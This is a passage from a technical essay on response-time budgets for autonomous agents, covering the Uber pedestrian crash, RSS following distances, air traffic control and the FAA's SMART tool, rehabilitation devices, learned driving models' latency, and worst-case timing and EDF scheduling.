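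When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. If the brakes had reached their permitted maximum immediately, the car would have hit her at under 20 mph instead of 39. But Uber limited how quickly the braking force could grow, to prevent harsh braking. Reaching the maximum therefore took 1.4 seconds, and the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The software's decision process did not account for this delay.

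The sensors had given enough warning. Uber later ran the recorded data through revised software, and the NTSB reported that this version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The car could also have used the time better by braking gently while it verified the hazard, since this loses little if the alarm is false and gains distance if it is real.

### Choosing a following distance

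Although a car can't control where a pedestrian appears, it can choose how far to stay behind the vehicle in front, so the calculation there runs in reverse, from the agent's response time to the distance it needs. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance systems, and wanted a safety standard that anyone could inspect and check mathematically.

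For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance d is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car. The response time, ρ, runs from the sensor input to the resulting control command. During this time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

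The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, on the pessimistic assumption that it accelerates throughout. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's shortest braking distance, because the front car also moves forward before it stops.

For two cars at 50 km/h, with a set at 2 metres per second squared, b at 4 and B at 8, a response time of half a second requires a gap of 23 metres, and a full second requires 34. At a steady speed, the car covers only 7 metres in the extra half-second, and the other 4 metres allow for the speed it might gain before braking. The formula can also be used to find a deadline. If traffic leaves a gap of 30 metres, the agent must respond within 0.8 seconds.

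*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that cars following the RSS rules do not collide in the direction of travel, and that the rules are optimal in that direction. It uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and the proof carries over to code compiled from the model. The guarantee depends on the values the developer enters. If ρ is the average response time, the theorem gives no protection when the software takes longer. A front car that hits a wall stops faster than it could by braking, so a deceleration limit based on braking does not cover that case.

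In some designs the response time changes during the journey. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) studies cars that save energy and computing power by sending part of their work, such as trajectory planning, to a remote computer. The radio link makes responses slower and more variable. The method therefore checks whether the gap is long enough for the remote response time and, if it isn't, whether it is long enough for the local response time plus the time needed to switch back to local computing.

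Suppose, in the example above, that the car responds in half a second with its own computer and in one second with the remote one, and that switching takes 0.05 seconds. Beyond 34 metres, it can use the remote computer freely. Between 24 and 34 metres, it keeps using the remote computer but prepares its own planner to take over, a state that Dehler and colleagues call "guarded". Below 24 metres, it switches back to its own computer and brakes. The system was safer in simulation than existing offloading methods, though the car spends less time using the remote computer. The team also ran the system on a real car.

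RSS also has a practical drawback. A gap of 34 metres at 50 km/h is about two and a half seconds of travel, and in dense traffic other drivers will often pull into it. Assuming that the rear car brakes harder, or the front car more gently, shortens the required gap, but then the guarantee covers fewer real emergencies. The developer has to defend the assumed braking rates to the assessor, much like the reference driver's reaction time in the UN rules.

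### Two aircraft 60 miles apart

In air traffic control, the harm to prevent is usually a loss of separation, which happens well before any collision. For example, two aircraft at the same height might be 60 nautical miles apart and flying straight towards each other at 450 knots each. Their closing speed is 900 knots, so they cover the 55 miles to the five-mile separation minimum in 3 minutes 40 seconds.

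That is the time until the breach, but an instruction has to come earlier to prevent it. A 30-degree turn by one aircraft will keep the two five miles apart only if it takes effect while they are still about 19 miles apart. They reach that distance after 2 minutes 43 seconds. Suppose it takes 15 seconds to give the instruction and hear the pilot repeat it, 10 seconds for the crew to act, and the equivalent of 13 seconds for the aircraft to turn. That leaves the controller, or an agent in the controller's place, about two minutes to notice the conflict and choose the turn. Turning both aircraft, or having one climb, would allow a little longer.

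Air traffic control doesn't rely on a single budget, however. Several layers of protection look different distances into the future:

| Layer | Typical look-ahead | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advisory in the cockpit | About 15 to 35 seconds | Pilots climb or descend as instructed |
| Conflict alert on the controller's screen | About 2 minutes | The controller gives an urgent instruction |
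| The controller's own plan | Several minutes, sometimes 20 or so | The controller adjusts routes, heights or speeds |
| The FAA's SMART planning tool | About 2 hours, with plans for much longer | Managers change routes and schedules |

The cockpit system calculates its advisories separately from the controller, as a last resort. Each of the other layers has to finish early enough for the next to work. In the example, a conflict alert two minutes before the breach comes 63 seconds before the 30-degree turn has to take effect. Radio, crew and turn take 38 of those seconds, leaving 25 for the decision. A language model that takes 19 seconds to respond, like the one that did badly in live computer games, would fit easily into the controller's original two minutes, but after an alert it would leave only six seconds to check the answer.

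### What SMART decides

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) looks for places where too many flights will need the same airspace or runway, so that managers can move some flights before congestion builds up.

The two-hour figure comes from US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy. In April 2026, before the FAA had chosen a supplier, he said the software would let controllers resolve conflicts an hour and a half or two hours ahead, rather than 15 minutes, according to The Air Current. Existing tools typically deal with near-term separation, according to AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*. In its June contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA promises to identify delays days, weeks and even months in advance, so two hours is probably near the short end of the intended range.

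SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, traffic volumes and controller staffing, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026). FAA specialists in Washington study the results and send recommendations to the national command center in Virginia, which passes them to the facilities concerned. Local managers decide whether to act, and SMART does not change any flight itself. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool as a planning layer, with controllers still responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

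SMART is therefore a planning aid with people at every step, and its deadlines are mostly soft. If a recommendation is late, a flight waits at the gate or burns more fuel, while controllers continue to separate traffic as before. A bad recommendation could still affect safety indirectly, for example by sending too many aircraft through one controller's airspace and leaving that controller less time for each conflict.

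The published results don't address that risk. The FAA introduced SMART around three Washington-area airports on 21 September 2026 and extended it to all 22 en route centers on 10 November. By then it had helped to reroute 180 flights, fewer than four a day, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA to suspend the tool until the agency answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation, but the FAA expanded the tool nationally only 50 days after its launch. The FAA did not answer the questions about testing and training in its announcement (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*).

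### A limb in a machine

For rehabilitation, the developer has to start from the patient's body. *Real-Time Multi-Agent Systems for Telerehabilitation Scenarios*, by Calvaresi, Marinoni and colleagues, reports a focus group with ten physiotherapists, who pointed out that some machines that bend a patient's knee after surgery can't detect pain or muscular resistance. These machines are meant to run unsupervised after the initial set-up. Such a machine can't detect a spasm, so there is no time budget to divide, and a faster processor wouldn't help until the machine had another sensor.

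Once a device can measure resistance, the calculation resembles the one for the car. Suppose the device bends a knee at 60 degrees per second, and the clinician allows 3 degrees of further movement after a spasm begins. If the motor can slow down by 2,000 degrees per second every second, it needs 0.9 degrees to stop. The knee moves through the remaining 2.1 degrees in 35 milliseconds, which is all the time the device has to sense the resistance and decide to yield. At 2 degrees per second, moving through the same 3 degrees would take 1.5 seconds.

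The 3-degree allowance is only an example, but the time scale is short because a muscle's stretch reflex begins roughly 20 to 50 milliseconds after the muscle lengthens, depending on the muscle. In spasticity, a common result of stroke or spinal injury, faster stretching provokes a stronger reflex. Moving the limb slowly therefore makes a spasm less likely, and it gives the device more time to yield.

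Falls allow a little longer. In laboratory experiments by Hsiao and Robinovitch in 1998, young adults fell unexpectedly from standing, and their hips hit the ground after about 0.7 seconds on average. A device must also cope with faster falls. An object dropped from a hip height of 0.9 metres lands in 0.43 seconds, which is a cautious lower limit for a person who collapses.

An exoskeleton may have to act sooner still. People often avoid a fall by taking a quick step, and their foot typically leaves the ground around 0.3 seconds after they lose their balance. An exoskeleton that keeps the leg on its programmed path can prevent that step. It would have to detect the stumble and release the leg within that time, or support the patient's weight and lower them safely.

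A cue must come early enough for the patient to react. Suppose someone bends their knee at 60 degrees per second and must not go beyond 70 degrees. If they need 0.4 seconds to hear a tone and stop, the knee moves another 24 degrees. An agent that takes 0.1 seconds to process the movement adds 6 degrees, so it has to trigger the tone from a measurement taken at 40 degrees. If processing took 0.6 seconds, the agent would have to act on a measurement taken at 10 degrees, when the repetition had hardly begun. Calvaresi and colleagues describe this danger when they warn that an overrunning task could make a patient continue past the safe range.

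The proposed system measures the knee with two wearable sensors, one on each side of the joint, and shows the movement on a tablet. The sensors' clocks must be synchronized. If the knee is moving at 60 degrees per second, combining readings taken 50 milliseconds apart can make the calculated angle wrong by up to 3 degrees. The developer has to subtract that error from the safe range before setting the deadline.

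### A late prompt and a user in danger

Most of a coaching agent's deadlines are soft, and the HeartSteps trial suggests that little is at stake in each one. Klasnja and colleagues (2019) gave 44 adults an activity tracker and a phone app for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app randomly sent either a suggestion suited to the user's situation, such as the weather and time of day, or nothing. The researchers compared how many steps people took in the next 30 minutes with and without a suggestion.

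Suggestions increased the step count by 14% on average, or about 35 steps on top of 253, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Suggestions to go for a walk increased the count by 24%, while those to interrupt sitting had no clear effect. The benefit faded from 66% at the start of the study to very little by the end.

The trial varied whether a prompt arrived but did not test how quickly its value falls with delay. Still, if an average prompt produces 35 extra steps, a delay can hardly lose more than that. The app also held back prompts when the user was driving or already walking. For this kind of task, a developer would do better to work on choosing a suitable moment than on saving a few seconds of computing time.

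When a user messages the agent about chest pain, the cause may be a heart attack, which can stop the heart. The chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by roughly 7 to 10% for each minute without resuscitation and defibrillation. An ambulance usually needs several minutes to arrive, and the agent can't shorten the journey, but it can respond within seconds by telling the user to call for help.

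Suicidal intent can leave equally little time. Simon and colleagues reported in 2001 that about a quarter of the people they interviewed who had survived nearly lethal suicide attempts had made the attempt less than five minutes after deciding to. A service whose staff review flagged messages every 15 minutes would reach many such people too late. To respond within five minutes, the developer might allow ten seconds to recognise the message and show a crisis line, and two minutes for a staff member to join the conversation.

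Even that division works only if the agent reads the message as soon as it arrives. Some coaching apps could reasonably save money by analysing conversations overnight, since a training plan can wait until morning. In such an app, a message sent at 9 p.m. might go unread for hours, however quickly the model could recognise the danger. The emergency check has to run on every message as it arrives, before any queued coaching work.

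## Choosing how the agent will decide within its deadline

Once the developer has divided the time budget, the agent needs a way to decide within its share. In the pedestrian example, the car had 0.2 seconds to predict the pedestrian's path and choose to brake. Careful planning often takes longer than that, and how long varies with the scene. A developer can put a fast layer beneath a slow planner, bring the planning inside a real-time system, or use an algorithm that always has an answer ready.

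### Layers, integration and anytime algorithms

In a layered design, a reactive layer turns the latest sensor readings directly into an action, while a slower planner above it works out goals and routes. A car's planner might take a second to choose a lane while the reactive layer checks the gap ahead every 20 milliseconds. A rehabilitation device practically requires this split because it may have only 35 milliseconds to yield to a spasm. The motor controller has to yield without waiting for the planner, which can choose the next exercise later. The developer can also replace the planner without changing the reactive layer, which has to meet the hard deadline.

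A reactive layer looks only a short way ahead, so it may avoid a deer by swerving into a ravine. One remedy is to compute the decisions in advance. The designers of ACAS X, a newer family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, calculated the best advisory for a huge number of possible encounters and stored the results in a table. In flight, the computer mainly looks up the answer.

In an integrated design, planning is a task like any other, with a known worst-case execution time and a reserved share of the processor. The agent can then consider the deadline when it chooses a plan, and reject any plan it could not finish in time. However, someone has to work out how long the planning itself could take in the worst case.

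An anytime algorithm produces a usable answer early and improves it while time remains. The route planner ARA\*, published in 2003, first finds a path at most, say, three times as long as the best one, and then keeps lowering that factor. In *RT-BDI*, Alzetta, Giorgini and colleagues describe an earlier agent design that works similarly, with one component that guarantees a minimal answer to each task and another that improves it if there is time. In an emergency, a coaching agent could show a crisis line at once and then compose a more personal message.

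An algorithm that works step by step is not necessarily anytime. For example, a language model stopped partway through its reasoning has often not yet named an action. In one comparison, Wen and colleagues cut off a reasoning model at a fixed length in their games, and it scored 0.01, while a model that answered without long reasoning scored 0.39.

### Which designs can give a hard guarantee

A hard guarantee that the agent will act on time requires an upper limit on how long each step between sensing and acting can take. A reactive layer can meet this requirement because it is a short program that does much the same work each time. An integrated design can also meet it if the limit includes planning time. An anytime algorithm can guarantee an answer by the deadline if its first answer comes within a known time, but it can't guarantee a good answer. The developer can ensure a first answer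 by starting the algorithm with a stored one, such as braking in the lane.

A separate planner that does not run in real time cannot guarantee a decision by the deadline. The number of possible plans grows steeply with the number of objects and actions, so a search that takes milliseconds in one scene may take minutes in another. A real-time scheduler can run each action on time once a plan exists, but it can't ensure that the planner finishes on time.

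The developer could stop the planner's search after a fixed time. The agent then needs a stored action or a reactive layer to give it something safe to do if the planner has returned nothing, and the guarantee that it acts by the deadline comes from this fallback. A reactive layer can provide that guarantee only if it never waits for the planner and the planner can't take its processor time.

### A real-time belief-desire-intention agent, step by step

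The 2020 proposal to combine real-time computing with explanation relied on the belief-desire-intention model, and *RT-BDI* works out how such an agent would decide. Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time BDI Agents*, added deadlines for whole goals, a program that creates new plans, and a simulation. The robot vacuum cleaner that *RT-BDI* uses as its example shows how the cycle works:

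1. The agent reads its sensors and updates its beliefs, such as the battery level or the fact that the bathroom is dirty.
2. It activates the goals whose conditions now hold. Each goal has a priority and, in the 2022 version, a deadline. Recharging has a priority of 0.3 when the battery is at 90% and 0.9 when it is at 10%, so a low battery outranks cleaning, which has 0.6.
3. For each goal, the agent looks for a stored plan that suits its beliefs and can finish before the goal's deadline. If it has none, it calls a separate planning program to create one.
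4. The agent keeps only plans that pass a scheduling test, which checks whether the processor can handle the new tasks on top of the existing ones. If there isn't room for everything, it drops the goals with the lowest priority.
5. The actions go to a scheduler, which runs the task with the nearest deadline. In the example, the robot interrupts its route calculation to check for obstacles and then resumes it, and both tasks finish on time.
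6. The agent checks that each action has the expected effect and that the plan's conditions still hold. If not, it aborts the plan and looks for another that can meet the deadline. If it finds none, it gives up the goal.

A car that can't find a plan for avoiding a pedestrian still needs a fallback, whereas an agent that can't find a plan for cleaning a bathroom can give up without causing harm.

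Traldi and colleagues tested the cycle in a video game in which one agent controls robots that collect resources. In one scenario, a player added a second robot at time 15. The agent registered it at time 20, when the current action ended, and replaced its plan with one that used both robots.

In another scenario, the planning program produced the best possible plan for two robots. As written, the plan took 600 time units and met every deadline. But when the agent tried to schedule it, the actions in the fourth step together needed more computing capacity than the system had, so the agent had to reject the plan. The planning program had treated the robots as always able to act in parallel, without accounting for the computing capacity this would require.

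These scenarios illustrate how the parts work together, but they do not measure how often the agent misses deadlines under load. Traldi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation also left out the time spent searching for plans and running the reasoning cycle. Step 3 therefore still depends on a planner with no time limit. They suggest using a planner that accepts an adequate plan instead of searching for the best one. Such a planner would usually be faster but would still need a time limit.

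The simulated agent also finished all the tasks it had already scheduled before reacting to outside events, which a car could not do if someone stepped into the road. Traldi and colleagues attribute this delay to the simulator, which was originally meant for scenarios fixed in advance.

### How long learned planners take

Many developers of autonomous vehicles now use a neural network trained on driving data instead of a search through possible plans. An end-to-end model is a single network that turns camera images into a path. A fixed-size network can help with timing because it does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for an empty road as for a crowded one.

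Vision-language-action models combine image recognition, language and control. Their decision time becomes less predictable when they reason in text before acting, because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the length of the text varies. Developers hope the reasoning will help in unusual situations.

Published response times for driving models range from a few hundredths of a second to more than ten seconds. The table draws on comparisons in *MindDrive* (2025), *AutoMoT* (2026) and *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026), and on measurements in *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The table is not a ranking, because the hardware differed.

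| Model | Time per decision | Distance covered at 50 km/h | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, slow mode | 10.5 s | 146 m | *AutoMoT* |
| OpenEMMA | 7.7 s | 107 m | *AutoMoT* |
| Curious-VLA | 1.6 s | 22 m | *Devil is in Narrow Policy* |
| ORION | 1.1 s | 15 m | *MindDrive* |
| AutoVLA, fast mode | 1.1 s | 15 m | *AutoMoT* |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.72 s | 10 m | Li and colleagues |
| MindDrive | 0.54 s | 8 m | *MindDrive* |
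| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | 0.15 s | 2 m | Li and colleagues |
| AutoMoT, waiting for its reasoning | 0.12 s | 2 m | *AutoMoT* |
| AutoMoT, not waiting | 0.04 s | 0.5 m | *AutoMoT* |

Alpamayo 1.5, an open model with 10 billion parameters, takes 717 milliseconds in total: 252 to process the images and other input, 272 to write a reasoning text of about 16 tokens, and 193 to refine the path. FlashDrive cut the total to 151 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card by reusing work from earlier images, drafting several tokens at once, skipping some of the refinement and doing part of the arithmetic at lower precision. In simulation, the collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15, but the rate of wrong-lane driving rose from 0.45 to 0.51.

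On a Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to build into a machine, the same changes cut the time from 3.8 seconds to 0.94. That would still be too slow for the pedestrian 30 metres ahead. Sending the command and building up braking force take 0.25 of the 1.2 seconds available, which leaves about 0.95 for everything else. If the pedestrian appears just after the model has taken in its images, the car has to wait for that run to finish and then for a second one. Two runs of the faster version take 1.9 seconds on the Jetson, which is too long, and 0.3 seconds on the workstation card, which would fit. Two runs of the original model on that card take 1.4 seconds, which is also too long.

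But a calculation for a hard deadline should not use typical times like these. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports averages, over 100 runs on one randomly chosen scene. The time increased with the number of reasoning tokens and of alternative paths, and the researchers cut it by up to 69%, partly by having the model write one reasoning text for all the paths. Alpamayo 1 stops writing when it reaches a maximum length, so a developer could time the model at that length, which would be a better start for a guarantee than an average.

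Other designs shorten the reasoning or let the agent act without waiting for it. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) replaces the reasoning text with two to six tokens that stand for driving decisions. *TacitVLA* (2026) trains a robot model to reason in text but doesn't make it wait for the text before acting. The model succeeded as often as a version that waited, with up to 3.4 times less delay. But the text no longer helps determine the action, so it can't be assumed to explain the action faithfully.

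### Pairing a fast model with a slow one

Learned planners can also use the layered design. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) started with LMDrive, a large driving model that needed 89 milliseconds per decision in a simulator that updated every 50 milliseconds. LMDrive therefore decided at every other update and repeated its last command in between. The paper added a small network that acts at every update, using the newest image and the large model's stored representation of the scene, which is refreshed five times a second. The small network trained with representations of varying age so that it would learn to cope with outdated ones.

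The car completed 94% of a route on average, up from 37%. But collisions with other vehicles rose from 3.2 to 11.2 per kilometre. The car now encountered traffic that the older version never reached, and the team concludes that the small network had not learned to handle it safely. A combined score that penalises infractions rose only from 28.8 to 32.9.

Unlike real traffic, the simulator also waited when a step ran late. The models needed 32 milliseconds per update, but the complete step, including handling sensor data, typically took 58, which was 8 milliseconds over the limit.

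Wen and colleagues paired language models in a similar way for their games. One model planned continuously, while a faster one read the planner's unfinished reasoning near the end of each step and chose an action. Under the greatest time pressure, the pair scored 0.58, against 0.05 for the planner alone. In the hardest games, the pair scored 0.50, against 0.15 for the fast model alone. The pair also did better in a test where time was measured by the clock, though each step of the game lasted six minutes.

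Schneider and colleagues instead trained a single model to judge how long to think. They began with slow games and gradually sped them up, and they gave the model new observations while it was still reasoning. In Frogger, where a frog has to cross a busy road, they counted how each game ended on an unfamiliar task at the highest speed:

| Model | Hit while still thinking | Lost through a bad move | Won |
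|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in games that paused | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Forced to answer within a fixed length | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| Trained to judge how long to think | 19% | 12% | 69% |

Separating bad moves from late ones helps developers sort failures, because more speed won't fix bad moves and better reasoning won't fix late ones. The trained model did best but was still late in 19% of games. It had learned to hurry, which is not the same as having a time limit. These results also come from a small model playing simple games, with time measured in tokens.

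*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four general-purpose models in a real Toyota Corolla with a safety driver. The models had to steer it around a 127-metre course of cones in a parking lot, and the car could keep moving while they computed the next command. The typical delay before a command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. Only Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, in almost five minutes. When its commands took effect, the car had typically moved about 4 metres since the last image Astra had received.

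The model set each command to expire after 5 to 60 seconds, at which point the car braked. A late decision therefore usually led to a stop, at least in an empty parking lot. But stopping made the next turn harder, because the steering took about four seconds to respond from rest and two when the car was rolling. Faster models would not have solved every problem, because eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first corner, where the models misread which side of the cones the lane was on. Each model had only one series of up to three attempts, so the comparison between models is weak.

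### Does the decision have to be symbolic?

Symbolic reasoning uses explicit facts, rules and goals, as the belief-desire-intention agent does. Those who would make it mandatory where lives are at stake argue first that statistical methods are uncertain. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) warns that learned systems often rely on correlations that may fail when the environment changes. Even in a familiar environment, a model that decides ten times a second and is wrong once in 10,000 decisions makes three or four mistakes an hour, and its average accuracy doesn't show when they will happen.

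*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) proposes that an agent with explicit reasons for its choices make the important decisions, above the software that handles continuous control. Because the agent has a limited set of distinct choices, a model checker (a program that explores every possible run) can prove that the agent never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. A network with billions of parameters is far too large for such an exhaustive check.

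But as Fisher and colleagues make clear, the proof covers the agent's decisions, not their effects. If a symbolic planner had received the Tempe software's wrong prediction of the woman's path, it could have passed the check and the car could still have hit her.

The main argument for using machine learning is that rules can't handle some of an agent's tasks. Bensalem et al. (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, say that developers turn to it because they cannot program certain functions and a trained model can cope with new data. Nobody has written rules that reliably recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, so even a symbolic planner in a car depends on learned perception. *GURU* (2026), which deals partly with air traffic around space launches, adds that symbolic systems become brittle in open worlds, where situations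 arise that the rules don't cover.

On this view, a learned component is acceptable if something else keeps it within limits. *GURU* finds this approach in the EASA and FAA aviation frameworks, where an independently designed monitor and hard limits constrain the learned component and a person supervises. It cites the FAA's SMART tool as an example in use, but SMART only advises people, so it is little evidence about agents that act by themselves.

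Robotaxis are better evidence that a developer can put a largely learned planner into service. Waymo has described its driving software as learned models that generate a path and a separate onboard layer that checks it, and its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. But reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses suggest that the checks missed a rule every human driver is expected to know.

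Some designs combine the two approaches. In *The Constitutional Controller*, Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2025) write traffic rules as explicit logic and add a learned estimate of how much the agent should doubt itself, given factors such as its speed and sensors. They tested it in a real-world study of aerial vehicles. In *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026) propose letting software reason freely while a programmable chip blocks messages that arrive too late or lack authorisation. They present only a concept, without a prototype or measurements.

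Both sides can accept explicit limits but differ over whether the agent also needs explicit reasons for choosing among the actions the limits allow. Supporters of symbolic reasoning can point out that limits stop only the dangers someone listed in advance, and that a swerve towards a ravine may not break any limit. Supporters of learning can answer that a symbolic agent's rules also have to be written in advance, and that a learned model may handle unlisted cases better.

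The evidence better supports requiring a simple component that can overrule any planner than requiring symbolic planning, which seems too strong as a general requirement. This component would enforce explicit limits and have a known running time. The protection it gives depends on how well the developer can state those limits. In air traffic control, a short program can check whether an instruction would keep two aircraft five miles apart, and a rehabilitation device can enforce a maximum force. Limits for coaching are much harder to state because nobody can write a formula for harmful advice. A list of forbidden words would miss a user who hints at suicide, so the check itself probably has to be a learned model.

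## Proving that the deadlines will be met

A simple component can override a planner in time only if it always finishes soon enough. To prove that it does, the developer needs the worst-case execution time of every piece of software with a hard deadline. The pieces must also meet their deadlines when they share the processor, and there must be a limit on how long data waits between them.

### Finding the longest running time

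Static analysis finds a worst-case execution time without running the program. A tool traces the paths through the code and adds up the time for the slowest one, using a model of the processor. The tool needs a limit on how often each loop can repeat. Suppose a car's collision check takes 2 milliseconds plus 0.2 milliseconds for each nearby object. Without a limit on the number of objects, the running time has no upper bound. If the developer caps the list at the 50 nearest objects, the check takes at most 12 milliseconds.

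Modelling the processor is harder. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and fetching other data from main memory can take a hundred times as long. The tool has to allow for the slower fetch unless it can prove that the data will be in the cache. If several processor cores share the main memory, a program on one core can also delay a program on another. An analysis that allows for all these delays at once can give a limit several times longer than any run in practice.

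Timing many runs and adding a margin is easier, but nobody can be sure the tests included the slowest case, and the size of the margin is a matter of judgement.

The timing of even a fixed-size neural network, whose workload hardly varies, is hard to analyse because the network usually runs on a graphics chip. Manufacturers publish little about how these chips divide up their work, and *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) points out that this makes timing analysis more pessimistic. The computer's main processor also has to start each run, through an operating system and driver software that don't guarantee response times. The graphics chip may slow down when it gets hot.

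Networks that share a chip compete for it. *DARIS* (2025) notes that running them one at a time sacrifices throughput for predictability. A safety measure can also increase the load on the chip. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) describes one such measure from an international technical report, in which several different networks vote on the answer to make it more robust.

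### Typical times and slow ones

*FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) ran one image-recognition network 100,000 times on several kinds of hardware. The input was the same every time, so the differences in running time came from the hardware and its system software, not the scene.

| Hardware | Longest run compared with the median |
|---|---|
| FPGA board (AMD Kria KR260) | 1.5 times |
| Idle consumer graphics card (RTX 4090) | 2.75 times |
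| Small computer for robots (Jetson Orin NX), worst series | 4.4 times |
| Data-centre graphics chip (NVIDIA L4), worst series | 23.6 times |

The longest response time measured on the Jetson kept rising during the test, so a shorter test would have underestimated it. Que and colleagues conclude that developers can measure a graphics chip's response time but can't put a firm upper limit on it.

Developers can calculate a firm upper limit on how long some steps take on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can configure. For example, one resizing step always takes 688,023 clock cycles, or 3.44 milliseconds at 200 million cycles per second, whatever the cameras record. Que and colleagues could calculate such limits for only 11.6 milliseconds of work per frame, and had to measure the rest. Their complete system, which maps the space around a car from six cameras, took about 1.3 seconds per frame,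 far too long for city traffic.

An added timer sends out the previous result, marked as out of date, whenever a new one is late. In tests with a lighter workload and a deadline of 100 milliseconds, an output always came within 110.2 milliseconds. But a pedestrian who first appeared in the missed frame would not be in the old result.

Other programs on the same computer can cause much longer delays. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) ran five image-recognition networks on a graphics card while the main processor was busy with other work. One network typically took 0.83 milliseconds, but its slowest run took over 98, even though the researchers had reserved a processor core for starting the runs. They then kept the whole loop on the graphics card, so that the main processor no longer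 had to start each run. The gap between the fastest and slowest runs shrank to less than 0.1 milliseconds for all five networks, although programs running side by side on the card could still delay one another.

Accuracy tests don't reveal such delays. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, tested an image-recognition network on a small computer. On the main processor, running other programs at the same time raised the network's average time from 14.5 to 104 milliseconds, and 1% of runs took 165 milliseconds or more. A medical device that works in cycles of 100 milliseconds would fall behind, yet the network's answers stayed the same. On the graphics chip, 99% of runs finished within 11 milliseconds under the same load. That is encouraging, but a 99th percentile would not show a delay as rare as the 98-millisecond one in NVIDIA's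 50,000 runs.

Benchmarks have the same weakness. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025) scores safety-critical driving tasks by the time within which 99.9% of runs finish, because a higher percentage would need much longer tests. One run in 1,000 can therefore be far too slow without affecting the score.

### Fitting the tasks onto one processor

Once every task has a worst-case execution time, the developer has to show that the tasks can share the processor. Earliest-deadline-first scheduling (EDF), which the robot vacuum cleaner used, always runs the task with the nearest deadline and interrupts it if a more urgent one arrives. Suppose a rehabilitation device runs three tasks on one processor:

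| Task | Longest running time | Interval between runs | Share of the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing the movement | 4 ms | 10 ms | 0.4 |
| Planning the exercise | 30 ms | 100 ms | 0.3 |
| Giving movement cues | 10 ms | 50 ms | 0.2 |

Each share is the longest running time, C, divided by the interval, T. If each run has to finish before the next one is due, EDF meets every deadline as long as the shares add up to no more than 1:

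C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ 1

Here they add up to 0.9, so the device meets all its deadlines. If the total were above 1, the tasks would need more time than the processor has, and no scheduling method could meet every deadline.

The device could miss deadlines even with a tenth of its processor time to spare if it did the work in the wrong order. If it handled tasks in order of arrival and never interrupted one, it would miss at least two sensing deadlines each time planning ran for its full 30 milliseconds. EDF would interrupt planning to take the readings.

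*Local Scheduling in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Calvaresi, Marinoni and colleagues, lists the conditions behind this test: the tasks repeat at regular intervals, they don't wait for one another or for a shared resource, and the operating system's own work takes no time. Real devices break some of these conditions. For instance, if the operating system needs 2% of the processor, the tasks' shares can add up to at most 0.98.

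Deadlines shorter than the interval need a different check. If the cues had to finish within 25 milliseconds, a quick version of the check would divide their running time by 25 instead of 50, giving a total of 1.1. But this version is stricter than necessary, and a more detailed calculation shows that the three tasks would still fit.

### A fixed share for explanations

Patients can ask for explanations at any time, and some take longer to produce than others. A constant bandwidth server gives such unpredictable work a fixed share of the processor, set by a budget of running time and a period. When a job uses up the budget, the scheduler refills it but postpones the job's deadline by one period. Under EDF, a later deadline means a lower priority, so a job that runs too long delays itself and not the other tasks. Linux has included this method since 2014.

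In the example, the remaining 0.1 of the processor's time can go to a server with a budget of 10 milliseconds every 100. If the patient asks why the device shortened an exercise, and the answer takes 45 milliseconds to compute, the server uses four full budgets and half of a fifth, so the answer is ready within 500 milliseconds. Sensing, planning and cues still meet all their deadlines. If the answer unexpectedly takes 80 milliseconds to compute, the patient may wait 800 milliseconds, but the device still takes every reading on time.

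If the patient needs the explanation within 300 milliseconds, because the next repetition is about to start, the server has only three budgets, or 30 milliseconds of computing, so the developer has to provide a simpler explanation. These figures assume that the server has its full budget when the request arrives. Jobs in the same server can also delay one another, so a progress report that shared this server could make the explanation late.

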